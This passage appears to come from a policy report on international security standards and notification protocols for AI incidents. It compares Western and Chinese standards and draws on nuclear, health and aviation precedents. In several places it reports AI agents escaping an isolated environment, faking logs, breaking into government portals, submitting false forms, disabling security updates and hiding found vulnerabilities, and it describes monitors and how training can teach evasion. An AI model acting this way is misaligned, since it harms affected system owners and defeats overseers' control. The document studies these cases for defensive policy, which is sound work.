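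Any such duty would not cover near misses unless lawmakers extended it to them, and the industry's argument is persuasive in those cases. A regulator that punished companies for reporting failed break-ins would hear about fewer of them. But the protection should cover only the report, so that investigators can still demand the underlying logs if the event later proves more serious. Protection could also depend on whether the company has warned the owner of the affected system. That condition would have given OpenAI's lawyers a reason to contact Services Australia in August.

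## Security standards that several countries already share

Governments can agree on how developers should protect their models without exchanging anything secret, so most of the legal obstacles to sharing threat information don't apply to common security standards. Agencies in 18 countries endorsed the first widely supported text in 2023. Later texts are more detailed, but most have support from fewer governments, and very few are binding on companies.

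### The guidelines of November 2023

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led the drafting of the Guidelines for Secure AI System Development, together with CISA, and published them on 27 November 2023, less than a month after the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, the agencies that endorsed them came from every G7 country and from others including Chile, Nigeria, Israel, Singapore and South Korea. CISA (2023) counted 23 endorsing organisations. The 18 countries represented do not include India, Brazil or China, although China had signed the Bletchley declaration earlier that month.

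The guidelines cover four stages of a system's life, with recommendations such as these:

- **Design.** Work out how somebody could attack the system, and restrict the actions a model can trigger in other software.
- **Development.** Check suppliers' security, and keep track of models, data and prompts so that a clean version is available after tampering.
- **Deployment.** Protect the model against theft of its weights and against distillation attacks.
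- **Operation and maintenance.** Log inputs, watch for changes in behaviour and share lessons with others.

The agencies assign most of this work to the provider because users typically lack "sufficient visibility and/or expertise" to judge the risks, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023). That reasoning has held up well, because the owner of a website that an agent breaks into knows even less about the model than the developer's customers do.

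The guidelines have no legal force. NCSC and CISA promised to review them regularly. The guidelines mostly address outsiders who attack a model, and they give developers little help with a model that looks for ways around its restrictions during training.

### Guidance on deployment, data and agents

In April 2024 the NSA, CISA and the FBI published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with agencies from the other four Five Eyes countries. It advises organisations that run models built by others to check digital signatures before loading a model, require administrators to log in with a method that resists phishing, and isolate the weights, for example in a hardware security module (a device that uses secrets without releasing them). A signature check would catch a tampered file from a lookalike publisher if the genuine publisher signs its models.

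In May 2025, the three American agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published further guidance, this time on the data that developers use to train and operate AI. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) summarises the recommendations, which include recording where data came from, signing approved versions digitally and processing data on trusted infrastructure. One danger the agencies considered is that an attacker could buy an expired web address that a public dataset still points to and put new content there. A stored fingerprint of the original content would reveal the change.

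In May 2026, six agencies from the Five Eyes countries published joint guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In one of their scenarios, a company lets an agent approve purchases and gives it wide access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

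In another example, which involves no attacker, an agent told to keep a server running as long as possible turns off security updates because installing them would require a restart. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during tests or hide vulnerabilities they have found.

The recommendation to use agents only for low-risk tasks is unrealistically cautious, since the agencies themselves observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. The guidance is also written mainly for organisations that build or use agents, so it was of little help to Services Australia, whose portal an agent happened to encounter. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) followed up with advice to log agents' actions, set alerts for unauthorised behaviour and keep a way to halt the agents.

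All three texts are voluntary, and the group of endorsers shrank from 18 countries to the Five Eyes or fewer. This is probably for convenience, since the Five Eyes agencies already clear publications together. A power company in Germany or Chile can read the advice on AI agents, but its government hasn't endorsed it.

### ETSI EN 304 223 and ISO/IEC 27090

Formal standards bodies offer a way to regain wider support. ETSI, a European standards organisation with members from more than 60 countries, published EN 304 223 around the start of 2026. The standard is based on a code of practice that the British government issued in January 2025, which built on the 2023 guidelines. It has 13 principles and covers the end of a system's life, a stage the guidelines lacked.

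The ETSI standard assigns duties to particular roles and separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"), which makes it easier to audit than agency advice. Operators must log system and user actions for use in investigations. Developers must test a model's security before releasing it. Both must prepare and test a plan for handling incidents, and anyone who retires a model or transfers it to a new owner must securely dispose of the old copies and data.

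EN 304 223 is voluntary for companies, but because it is a European Standard, the national standards bodies in ETSI's system must adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. It therefore has a firmer status than the Five Eyes guidance. Following it doesn't establish compliance with the EU's AI Act, because only standards the European Commission has formally recognised for that purpose can do so. ETSI wrote it as a baseline for every kind of AI system, so it doesn't specify how strong a frontier developer's defences must be.

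ISO/IEC 27090 comes from the committee behind ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known standard for managing information security. It explains how to detect and reduce threats particular to AI, such as poisoned training data, inputs altered to fool a model, and attempts to extract a model or its data by querying it. In 2025 it was a Draft International Standard, the stage at which national bodies vote on a complete text. The final version may have appeared since. The draft gives guidance, not requirements, so an auditor couldn't certify a company against it.

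Its main attraction is that the Chinese and American standards bodies both have a vote on the committee, whereas the agency guidance had no Chinese input.

### RAND's five security levels

Unlike these texts, RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, defines how capable a thief the developer must be able to stop. The researchers identified 38 ways to steal weights and described five classes of attacker by budget, staff and skill. Each class has a matching security level, which a developer reaches if it can probably defeat most attempts by that class.

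| Level | Attacker | Typical budget for one operation | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to US$1,000 | Prompt updates, basic access control |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to US$10,000 | Encrypted weights, central monitoring |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to US$1 million | Few copies, few authorised staff, a programme to detect disloyal employees |
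| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Up to US$10 million | Stronger isolation, hardware that keeps weights encrypted during use |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to US$1 billion | Completely isolated networks, physical limits on outgoing data |

A physical limit on outgoing data works because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. If the weights take up one terabyte and the only link out of the building carries one megabyte a second, copying them would take about eleven and a half days, during which monitors could notice the traffic. A page of text would still get out in a fraction of a second.

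There is little independent evidence of which security level developers reach today. No outside auditor seems to have published a rating of a frontier developer against RAND's security levels. Google DeepMind refers to these levels in its safety framework, and when Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard wasn't meant to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. These statements describe the companies' aims and don't show how their security would perform in a real attack.

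A criminal case offers firmer, though dated, evidence. According to US prosecutors, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and software between 2022 and 2023 and uploaded them to a personal account, and Google didn't notice for months. A jury later convicted him. He took no model weights, and Google has had years to improve, but at that time one of the richest AI developers failed the test for level three, which is stopping an insider.

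The Hugging Face breach is more recent but less directly relevant, because OpenAI's agents weren't trying to steal a model. However, they got out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated, and isolation is central to the two highest levels. A thief could use a similar flaw to steal a model's weights.

### The American practices of October 2026

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, is the most detailed text on that kind of escape. It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Its definition of a control incident is already influencing American policy. Participants in NIST's AI consortium gave feedback on it, according to The Vanguard USA. No foreign agency co-wrote it, so it isn't yet an international standard, but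 it deals with the problem that the 2023 guidelines largely missed.

Before an incident, developers should give an agent only the access its task requires, use fresh infrastructure for each run where possible, and stop agents from communicating outside the intended channels. They should route network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows connections only to listed destinations. The agencies want developers to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Developers should also rehearse their response, set up an address where outsiders can report problems, and start a run only when senior leaders accept the risk.

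When an incident begins, developers should already be monitoring the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, as National Law Review explains. They can also plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something outside its limits. After an alarm, the system should automatically stop the agent, and staff should pause similar agents and cancel any passwords or keys the stopped agent obtained. Investigators need a record of what the agent did and what it tried but failed to do. People should verify the main facts with help from a model of a different family, presumably because a closely related model might share the fault or overlook it.

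After the incident, the developer rebuilds the environment from verified copies and checks that shutdown mechanisms and monitors work. It can replay the agent's actions to see whether the new controls would have caught them. If the incident happened in training, the repair must not teach the model to hide better, since a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor instead of the forbidden act. The developer should also tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if it only passed through them.

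A list of permitted websites would probably have prevented both the Medicare break-in and Anthropic's false visa applications, since neither task required access to the site that the agent used. It would have been less reliable at Hugging Face, where the agents escaped through a flaw in the proxy. Only a second barrier or monitoring beyond the proxy could have stopped them there.

The agencies also recommend clear instructions, but these can mislead if the testers have their own facts wrong. According to TechRadar, the instructions in Anthropic's break-ins wrongly described the setting as an offline simulation, after a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner.

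In the TechRadar column, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects mainly that the practices leave out the victims. He estimates that about half of the known incidents reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training an agent. He adds that the list of things to monitor omits the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts in other people's systems. He advises outside organisations to keep their own logs where an agent can't alter them, and to treat the agent's account of events as an unverified claim. This advice is sound, particularly after agents faked logs in the Hugging Face breach, although Mitiga sells security to potential victims and would be expected to notice the gap.

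Developers could also disagree about what counts as a control incident. The agencies left a common severity score for future work. In its announcement, NSA (2026) described control incidents as actions with "real-world impacts", but the guidance expressly includes events that affect nobody outside the developer. A company that relied on the announcement might not record an escape that it contained before anyone outside was affected. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response, which may resolve some of these differences.

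### Comparison with Chinese standards

China's closest equivalent to the ETSI standard is GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard for the security of generative AI services, in force since November 2025. TC260, the committee responsible for China's cybersecurity standards, wrote it. Much of the standard concerns content. Under the 2024 document on which the committee based it, providers were to reject a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of a sample was unlawful or harmful, maintain at least 2,000 test questions, and separate their training systems from those that serve the public.

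The T in the standard's name marks it as recommended, but in practice it is closer to an obligation. Providers of influential public services must file a security assessment, which the authorities judge against the standard. The underlying rules don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the Chinese public.

A second text, the voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, appeared in September 2025. It discusses the loss of human control over AI and the misuse of models whose weights are public, so Chinese officials recognise both dangers. But it describes risks and general remedies without the practical detail of the American practices.

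| Point | 2023 guidelines and ETSI | American practices of 2026 | Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Limits on access to models, data and connected tools | Least possible access and a list of permitted destinations | Separate training and public systems, plus general cybersecurity rules |
| Supply chain | Checks on suppliers and components | Verified copies when rebuilding | Checks on data sources; registered foundation models under the 2024 document |
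| Logging | Required by ETSI, with no fixed period | Tamper-resistant logs of agents' actions | Network logs for at least six months, by law |
| Weight theft by states | Weights need protection, but no level of attacker | Attention to channels for copying weights | No equivalent of RAND's levels |
| Agents in training | Little specific advice | Main subject | Loss of control as a general risk |
| Proof of compliance | Auditable in ETSI's case, but voluntary | None required | Assessment filed before a public launch |

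Access control, supply chains and logging are the easiest areas in which to start a common standard, since engineers in China and the United States already handle them in much the same way. China has adopted ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, as a national standard. Supply chains may be harder to agree on than the table suggests. The Western texts tell a company to examine its supplier's security, but the 2024 Chinese document told providers who build on someone else's model to choose one registered with the Chinese authorities, which in effect excludes American models.

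Governments find it harder to agree on a shared standard against theft by states because the likely thieves are among those negotiating it. The EU's code of practice has signatories define the attackers they intend to stop. It names outsiders and insiders but largely lets each company choose which state attackers, if any, to include. The United States and China could still both require their developers to reach, for example, RAND's security level four without admitting that either spies on the other. But this would make spying harder for both countries' intelligence agencies, and it wouldn't protect the weights of models whose developers publish them.

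The main obstacle to shared standards for agents in training is that the work is new. The UN's telecommunication agency has increased its security projects on AI agents from eight to 25 in a year, according to Biometric Update. It could use the American practices as a draft. It would help to know which of these practices work, but none of the texts includes data on how often a measure prevented an incident. Hoefer argues that a growing body of incident reports could give standards bodies that evidence.

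China and the West differ most in how companies must prove compliance. A Chinese provider must submit its assessment to the authorities before launching a public service, although the assessment mostly covers what the model writes. American developers face no comparable check, but they may have to account for themselves later. On 3 December the US attorney general told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records reliably show what its AI did and what people had instructed it to do. The memo creates no new duty to keep records, but it singles out arrangements under which a model's provider stores no prompts or answers (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*).

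National Law Review expects courts, too, to use the October practices to judge whether a developer acted reasonably. If that happens, American companies will have a strong reason to follow the practices, even though they are voluntary. This would be less useful to a foreign agency whose server an AI agent has entered, because lawsuits take years and Chinese assessments go to Chinese regulators.

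## What an international notification protocol would need

When a foreign AI agent enters an agency's server, the agency needs to be notified within hours, but none of the shared security standards requires the developer's government to do so. Governments already have rules for similar problems in nuclear energy, public health and aviation. These rules don't transfer directly to AI, but they contain tested answers to questions that the AI declarations of 2026 left open, such as who must notify whom and what the first message must contain.

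### Nuclear accidents

After the reactor explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement for almost three days. By then, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted a convention on early notification five months after the accident, and it entered into force a month later. It has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

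The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) applies when radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The country responsible must "forthwith notify" the states at risk, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must then promptly send what it knows about the cause, the release and the protective measures, update this information as the emergency develops, and answer reasonable questions from affected states. The convention doesn't set a deadline in hours.

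The system worked in March 2011, when Japanese officials told the IAEA about the emergency at the Fukushima Daiichi plant on the day of the earthquake. It failed in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility and no state admitted to an accident. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so even a government that admitted the release could have argued that it fell below the threshold for notification.

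Europeans at least knew that something had happened, because instruments can detect radiation without help from the country it came from, and wind patterns indicate its source. An AI agent working through rented servers leaves no comparable evidence.

### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations bind 196 countries, according to WHO, the UN's health agency. The current text, in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), has a short list of diseases that countries must always report, including smallpox and any new subtype of human influenza. For other events, national officials answer four questions:

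- Is the public health impact of the event serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. The 24 hours start when officials finish their assessment, not when they first hear of the outbreak. An annex requires countries to develop the capacity to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so a country can notify WHO three days after the news reaches its capital and still meet both limits. Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand proposed adding the 48-hour limit to the notification article itself, according to a WHO (2023) compilation, but the adopted article doesn't include it.

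In April 2009 American officials reported two children with a new swine influenza virus to WHO, three days after identifying the first case. Both children recovered, so a reporting rule based on deaths would have missed the start of a pandemic. The International Health Regulations worked less well a decade later. WHO learned of a pneumonia cluster in Wuhan from public sources on 31 December 2019 and asked China about it the next day. China replied on 3 January, although the regulations require a first answer within 24 hours. The Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* notes that governments debated whether WHO had enough authority during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

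Unlike a virus, an unreleased AI model has a developer with trade secrets to protect, and only that developer can study it. Foreign laboratories can study a virus themselves once travellers carry it abroad.

### Air accidents

Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries where it was registered, designed and built can take part. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that Annex 13 also requires investigations of near misses and follows a no-blame principle.

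Aviation also has channels for individuals to report safety problems. NASA collects confidential reports on behalf of the US aviation regulator, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). A pilot who reports an unintentional mistake within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Pilots can confide in NASA more easily than in the regulator because NASA doesn't license them.

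In January 2008 a British Airways Boeing 777 lost engine power and landed short of the runway at Heathrow, but nobody died. British investigators, working with American counterparts, found that ice had probably blocked the fuel flow, and the engine maker redesigned the affected part for aircraft around the world. This kind of cooperation worked less well after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. Investigators published a preliminary report within a month, but regulators let the plane keep flying, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people.

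AI has no equivalent of the specialist teams that investigate air accidents. AI incident databases cover many industries and have no such staff, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). The wreckage of a plane is in the country where the crash happened, but most evidence about an AI agent stays with its developer.

### The parts of a protocol

Governments would have to agree on ten points. Each has several workable options, and each option has likely opponents.

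| Part | Main options | Who would probably object |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Only uninstructed acts by AI agents, or also attacks that people make with AI and thefts of models | Intelligence agencies, if the scope could include their own operations |
| Threshold | Proven harm, a risk of harm, or a fixed list of events | Developers, if it is low; countries without developers, if it is high |
| Deadlines | "Promptly", or a number of hours from detection or from assessment | Company lawyers and small developers, if time is short |
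| Contact points | Existing cyber contacts, new AI offices, or direct messages from company to victim | Governments that want to control what their companies tell foreigners |
| Minimum content | What the victim needs for repairs, or also the cause and details of the model | Developers and armed forces, if model details are compulsory |
| Use and onward sharing | Free use, use for defence only, or the sender's consent each time | Police and regulators, if limits are strict; rival states, if they are loose |
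| Protection for the reporter | None, protection for the notice, or immunity for the whole incident | Victims and prosecutors, if there is immunity |
| Recipient's duties | A receipt, or also preserving evidence and replying with findings | States with few cybersecurity staff |
| Exercises | Test messages, or full simulations | Agencies that don't want rivals to learn how fast they react |
| Review | Fixed dates, or after every serious case | Legislatures that don't want officials to add duties |

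**Scope.** The nuclear convention covers reactors "wherever located" but does not list nuclear weapons, although states may report other accidents voluntarily. Governments will probably insist on a similar exception for deliberate military and intelligence operations with AI. A state could then hide an embarrassing accident by calling it an intelligence matter, but the main military powers would be unlikely to sign without the exception. The sender shouldn't have to prove an event was accidental. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria for international escalation because responders can rarely establish it early.

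The protocol would need a threshold for notification, and "loss of control" would be a poor one because it covers too much. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that even a chatbot that gets around a guardrail technically qualifies. It also describes a three-level scale from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation: harm without national-level consequences, severe damage that is difficult to contain, and permanent catastrophe. A treaty that required notification only from the middle level up would exclude the Medicare break-in.

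A fixed damage threshold could miss serious events, since a developer may see its model help with a biological weapon but never learn what happened next. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm, when a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, when its weights are stolen, or when the developer loses control of it. They applied their eight criteria to ten incidents and found that five needed international coordination, two needed an alert and three needed no international response. The same team wrote the criteria and judged the results, so this is weak evidence that the criteria work. Their criticism of existing laws is more convincing because readers can check it against the legal texts.

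**Deadlines.** The clock should start when a developer has good reason to think that its system has affected somebody abroad. If it starts only after an assessment, as in the health regulations, a slow assessor can delay notice without breaking the rule. A reasonable timetable would be a first notice within 24 hours, an update within 72 hours and a fuller account after 30 days, with corrections at any time.

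Internal approval can delay notification. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* requires the national contact to get the health ministry's approval before reporting a listed disease, although the contact may discuss a strongly suspected case with WHO before it is confirmed. An official on night duty should have standing permission to send the first notice of an AI threat.

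**Contact points.** The nuclear and health systems both require contacts available at any hour, and countries must confirm their health contacts every year. AI notices also need authentication, because a criminal could write to a ministry, claim that an AI agent had entered its network, and attach malware disguised as a repair tool. Governments should exchange digital signing keys in advance, and the recipient should call back on a number it already holds if a notice looks suspicious.

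The nuclear convention requires only data "as then available", a standard that also suits a first AI notice. That notice should state at least when the agent acted, which addresses it used and reached, what it did there, whether it has stopped and whom to call. It should mark each fact as confirmed or suspected. One line on the agent's assignment would help the recipient judge intent. The developer could withhold the agent's weights, full prompts and test scores.

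**Use, onward sharing and protection.** Recipients of nuclear data may use it freely unless the sender supplied it in confidence. WHO normally keeps a country's notice from general circulation until a condition is met, such as confirmed international spread. An AI protocol could let the recipient pass technical details to the owners of affected systems immediately, but require consent before the recipient circulates an unrepaired flaw. A promise not to use the flaw for spying would be nearly impossible to enforce, which is another reason to leave the flaw out of the first notice. Protection for the reporter could partly follow the pilots' model, with no penalty for an honest notice but no immunity for the break-in.

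After the first 737 MAX crash, the warning arrived but the response was inadequate, so a protocol should also set duties for whoever receives an AI notice. The recipient should acknowledge it within a few hours, preserve its own logs and tell the sender what it finds. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that institutions build response capacity to match the number and severity of incidents they expect. A small country could meet these duties through a regional response team. Affected governments also need a way to ask about an incident before they receive a notice. The nuclear convention lets them ask only for further information once a notice has arrived, but under the health regulations WHO can ask a country about an outbreak it hasn't reported, and the country must reply.

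**Exercises and review.** A test message at a random hour each month would show whether anyone answers, and a yearly simulation would test judgement. Governments could put the notification threshold in an annex and review it every year, because AI changes faster than nuclear reactors do. Changes to the annex could apply to every country except those that object, which would keep the old threshold.

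### An illustrative threshold test

The test below is only an illustration, modelled on the health regulations. It applies when an AI system has entered, changed or disrupted a computer system in another country without the owner's permission, or has tried to. Officials then answer four questions.

- **Harm:** Could the event hurt people or interrupt a public service?
- **Control:** Did the AI system do something its operator hadn't instructed?
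- **Spread:** Could the same thing be happening to other systems?
- **Misreading:** Could the affected government take it for a deliberate attack?

Officials must send a notice if they answer yes to at least two of the questions. If they still can't answer a question 24 hours after the first alarm, they count it as a yes. An event that disrupts a hospital, a power grid or nuclear command requires immediate notice, whatever the other answers are.

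Suppose a Canadian developer is testing an unreleased agent and asks it how often farmland changes hands in Kenya. The agent finds an exposed password and enters the government's land registry.

| Hours after entry | What people know | Yes answers | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | None | Nothing |
| 3 | An alarm shows traffic to an address in Kenya that isn't on the permitted list | Control | The developer stops the agent and saves its logs; the 24 hours begin |
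| 7 | The address belongs to a government registry | Control, misreading | The developer alerts Canada's contact point |
| 9 | No new facts | Control, misreading | Canada sends Kenya a signed first notice |
| 11 | The signature is genuine | Control, misreading | Kenya acknowledges; the registry blocks the password and preserves its logs |
| 26 | The agent changed three ownership records | Harm, control, misreading | Kenya restores the records and tells Canada |
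| 50 | Another copy of the agent tried the same method in Peru | All four | Canada notifies Peru |
| 75 | The developer has compared both sets of logs | All four | Canada corrects its first notice, which said that the agent had only read data |

Nobody knew about the changed records when the first notice went out. If Canada had waited for a complete account, someone might have bought land relying on a false entry. The test would also have required notice in the Medicare case, because the agent acted without instructions and entered a government system. Since OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by 12 August, Australia should have heard by 13 August, four weeks before the actual email.

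Another agent downloads thousands of files from Norway's statistics office. The developer mistakenly thinks they are confidential, answers yes to the test's questions on control and misreading, and has its government send a notice. Two hours later Norway replies that anyone may download the files, and both sides close the case. One such mistake matters little, but many would matter. Suppose a developer's monitors raise 2,000 alarms a month, of which 20 are real foreign intrusions. If the test catches 90 per cent of the real ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, the developer sends 18 justified notices and 99 mistaken ones, so only about 15 per cent of its notices are worth acting on. A brief human check before sending would be worth the delay.

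A protocol could miss an incident spread across many runs, such as an agent sending one false form to each of 300 public offices in 40 countries. If the developer's staff review each run separately, they will answer yes only to the question about control and send no notification. Gomez and colleagues identify this weakness in the EU and Californian AI rules, and contrast them with the EU's rules for financial firms, which require companies to combine incidents with the same root cause. A monthly search for behaviour repeated across runs would fix much of the problem.

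The opening condition can also be too narrow. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so an American agent's attack on it might count as a domestic matter, even though developers around the world use the platform. The condition should therefore cover attacks on domestic systems that other countries depend on.

### What rivals could check

A government that receives a notice will want to know whether it is true. Over time, it will also want to know whether the sender has kept quiet about other incidents, which is much harder to establish.

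Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025) examined which research a country could share with its rivals without giving away an advantage. They considered four dangers of joint work: it could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a rival a chance to commit sabotage. They judged verification methods and shared protocols easier to cooperate on than shared infrastructure or evaluations of models. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, while a good evaluation may include techniques for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities.

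Suitable protocols could include a common definition of an AI incident, rules on what information goes to whom, and standards for protecting model weights. There is a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

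The conclusion is plausible but rests on the researchers' judgement. They didn't measure how much information any of these projects would leak, and none of the institutions they list is in China. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that states use standards negotiations to favour their own companies. An incident definition could become political in the same way if, for example, it covered American agents but not attacks made with openly published Chinese models.

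Kenya could check Canada's notice by comparing the times and commands in it with the registry's own records. Neither side needs the model's weights for this. The developer can also use a standard cryptographic method to commit to its log without handing it over. It computes a fingerprint, or hash, of each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until one remains, which it sends with the first notice.

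If Kenya later asks about one command, the developer reveals that entry and one neighbouring fingerprint from each level. Kenya then recomputes the final fingerprint and checks whether it matches. A log of about a million entries requires only 20 neighbouring fingerprints, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The developer should mix random data into each entry before fingerprinting it, or the recipient could guess short commands and test them against the fingerprints.

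This proves that nobody altered the entry after the notice, but not that the log was complete or accurate to begin with. Agents have faked logs before, so the fingerprints should come from a network gateway that the agent can't change.

**Identifying the model.** Investigators who want to repeat an incident need to know that the developer has given them the right model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how a secure area of a chip could compute and sign a fingerprint of a model's code and weights. An inspector could compare this with a fingerprint from the original run without seeing the weights. The method is nearly worked out in theory for basic evaluations, but existing hardware may not be secure enough for use between states.

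*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the secure mode on current AI chips doesn't yet support work spread over several chips, while frontier training runs use hundreds or thousands. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents a service that runs its models in such a mode. The same paper estimates that providers could adapt existing infrastructure to meet a legal requirement within two to three years.

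**Detecting unreported incidents.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how the operator of a computing cluster could prove to a distrustful outsider that it ran no undeclared work. Such proof would help enforce a limit on training, but it would do less for incident reporting because an agent could escape during a declared test. Records of the traffic leaving the cluster might still help investigators confirm a suspected intrusion.

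*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for verifying AI agreements, of which seven include on-site inspectors and four include monitoring on the chips themselves. But the United States and China are unlikely to admit inspectors just to check that they have reported every stray agent. Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors could learn about a data centre's security, and that a rival could plant a hidden weakness in jointly developed tools. They suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

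Export controls could provide a trial for verification methods. One method in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre covers roughly 200 kilometres in a millisecond and must travel both ways, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. This could reveal a smuggled chip, but not what a model running on it has done. For incidents, comparing logs is the most useful check available now, and governments will have to tolerate some uncertainty about whether a country that reports no incidents has had none.

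### What needs a treaty and what could start now

Officials could start on several parts of the protocol under their existing authority. They could add AI specialists to their entries in the UN's cyber directory, exchange signing keys, agree on a one-page first notice and send test messages. They could also apply the threshold questions to the same ten past incidents and compare their answers. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal for Washington and Beijing was simply a conversation about how each sees the risks of advanced AI. Comparing answers on past incidents would give that conversation a concrete subject without requiring either side to disclose anything new.

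Giving a victim the right to be told takes a binding agreement between states, along with national laws that require developers to inform their governments. Binding limits on how recipients use a notice, inspections on foreign soil and compulsory settlement of disputes would also need a treaty. Compulsory settlement may be unnecessary at first. The nuclear convention, for example, provides for arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but lets a state opt out of both when it joins.

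Drafters could save time by borrowing two other features. The nuclear convention needed only three states to enter into force, and a state could apply it provisionally before that. Amendments to the health regulations bind every country that doesn't reject them by a deadline, which for most countries was ten months after the 2024 notification. The United States rejected those amendments in July 2025, citing sovereignty, and would probably resist the same procedure for AI. A convention that countries join one by one would suit the United States better, though the first three to join might not have a frontier developer among them.
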